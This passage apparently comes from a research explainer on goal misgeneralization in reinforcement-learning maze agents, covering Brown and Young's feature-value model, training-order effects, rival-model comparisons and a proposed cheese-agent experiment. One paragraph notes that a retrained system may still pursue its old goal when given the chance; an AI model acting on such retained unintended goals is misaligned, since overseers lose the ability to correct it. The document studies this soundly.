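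The full model also predicts choices. Suppose an agent trained on a red cross must choose between a blue cross and a red ring. With the fitted numbers, the model predicts that the agent will go to the blue cross in 58 percent of episodes, the red ring in 9 percent, and neither in the rest. The gap is wider than shares of 0.66 and 0.34 would suggest, partly because the fitted starting value is negative, so every object has a negative value in the model before training. Rings start lower than crosses, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings slightly further through feature confusion.

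These saliencies don't carry over to other settings, so saliency has to be measured separately for each environment and set of objects. Brown and Young's agents usually favored shape over color, which Brown and Young attribute to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the kind commonly used to process images. Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks, but their agents favored color.

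Fitting the scales to behavior also raises the circularity problem discussed earlier. Brown and Young avoid most of it by testing the model on agents left out of the fit, where it did nearly as well as on the agents included. But because the scales can take any values in the fit, the results can't show that shares depend on the square of the scale rather than some other power.

### What agents keep from earlier training

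The projection formula also predicts what happens when the target changes. Here are the contributions it gives for two targets that share a color, ignoring feature confusion, starting from zero and setting the total to 1.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
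| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

An agent that has learned to value red already gives a red cross more than half its final value, so it learns less about crosses in the second stage. This is partial blocking. Brown and Young found the same pattern. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less, and red more, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Agents often valued crosses much less when crosses came second in training than when they came first. Performance usually dropped when an agent's target changed, but not for some agents whose new target had a feature they already pursued.

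When two targets share no feature, the formula predicts that training on the second doesn't change the values learned from the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. The order of training had no strong effect in such cases. A designer could therefore train a real system on a new goal and see it pursue that goal reliably, yet the system could still pursue the old goal when it had the chance.

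### Rival models

Brown and Young compared their model with several others by loss, the average KL divergence between predicted and observed frequencies. Lower is better, and 0 would be a perfect match. The last column gives the loss on two-stage agents for models fitted only to single-stage agents.

| Model | Fitted numbers | Loss, all agents | Loss, two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.151 | 0.185 |
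| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 57 | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds pairs of features, without confusion | 67 | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| Without confusion (the squared-scale rule) | 12 | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 57 | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0 | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Free value for each feature in each agent | 2,980 | 0.125 | |
| Free value for each object in each agent | 7,152 | 0.092 | |

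The last two rows use each agent's own test behavior, so they show the best that any model of each type could do and are not predictions. Giving every object its own value reduces the loss from 0.368 to 0.092. Restricting each value to a sum over the object's features achieves 88 percent of that reduction, so a fixed linear split describes most of each agent's average behavior. The full model achieves 79 percent from the training history alone, and the squared-scale rule achieves 69 percent with only 12 numbers.

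The comparison also provides some evidence against simple addition. Adding pairs of features to the squared-scale rule, so that a red cross can be worth more or less than red plus cross, reduces the loss from 0.177 to 0.161. Modeling feature confusion instead reduces the loss further, with fewer parameters. This favors confusion as the explanation, but Brown and Young did not test a model with both.

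The model that ignores order does almost as well as the full one on all agents. This is partly expected, because the formula predicts an effect of order for only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without a second object in the maze. Of the rest, 48 had targets with no feature in common and 8 had the same target twice. The full model has a clearer advantage when predicting two-stage agents from single-stage ones.

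The model correctly predicts the preferred object for 87.7 percent of pairs when the comparison uses the fraction of all episodes that end at each object. Leaving out episodes that end at neither object lowers this to 79.0 percent. Both figures again exclude near ties, but the second includes many pairs in which the agent rarely went to either object.

All of this evidence comes from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many similar training sequences partly make up for this, but they can't say how much two agents with identical training would differ. Linearity is also an assumption. It suits objects with one color and one shape unusually well, but a goal such as honesty may not divide into parts whose values add up.

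### Fixed shares or goals that depend on context

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to. Brown and Young measured each preference over 100 episodes in random mazes, so differences in layout averaged out. A score of 70 percent for the red object could come either from an agent that chooses red with that probability in every maze, or from one that always chooses red in 70 percent of mazes and never in the rest. By contrast, Mini and colleagues varied the layout but kept the same two attractions, so their results don't show whether the values of features add together.

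Fixed shares require little information and predict well which of two objects an agent will usually prefer, but they are less reliable for predicting what it will do in a particular room. The cheese agent's behavior depended strongly on where the cheese was, and a fixed split can account for this only with a corner feature that spreads over the whole maze. Mini and colleagues lengthened the walk to the cheese while keeping two straight-line distances constant, and the agent became far less likely to pursue it. However, this result doesn't distinguish a fixed split with discounting from a context-dependent goal, because both predict it.

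A better test would measure how much the cheese adds in different places. At a fork, the mouse would choose between a test spot and an empty dead end, both the same number of steps away. The test spot would be either near the corner or far from it, with or without cheese. Suppose that without cheese, the mouse chooses the test spot 60 percent of the time near the corner and 40 percent of the time far from it. If adding cheese raises the 60 percent to 82, it triples the odds. Under a fixed split with a logistic choice rule, cheese should also triple the odds far from the corner, raising the 40 percent to 67. If the desire for cheese depends on context, the 40 percent would rise much less, perhaps to 45.

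The comparison works even if the corner attracts the mouse from everywhere in the maze, because the empty spots measure that attraction separately. Repeating the comparison with the cheese signal written directly into the tracking channels would help show whether any difference comes from what the mouse detects or from what it values. With Brown and Young's agents, researchers could also predict the size of the effect from saliencies fitted to other agents, and train several seeds for each sequence of targets to see how much the result varies by chance.
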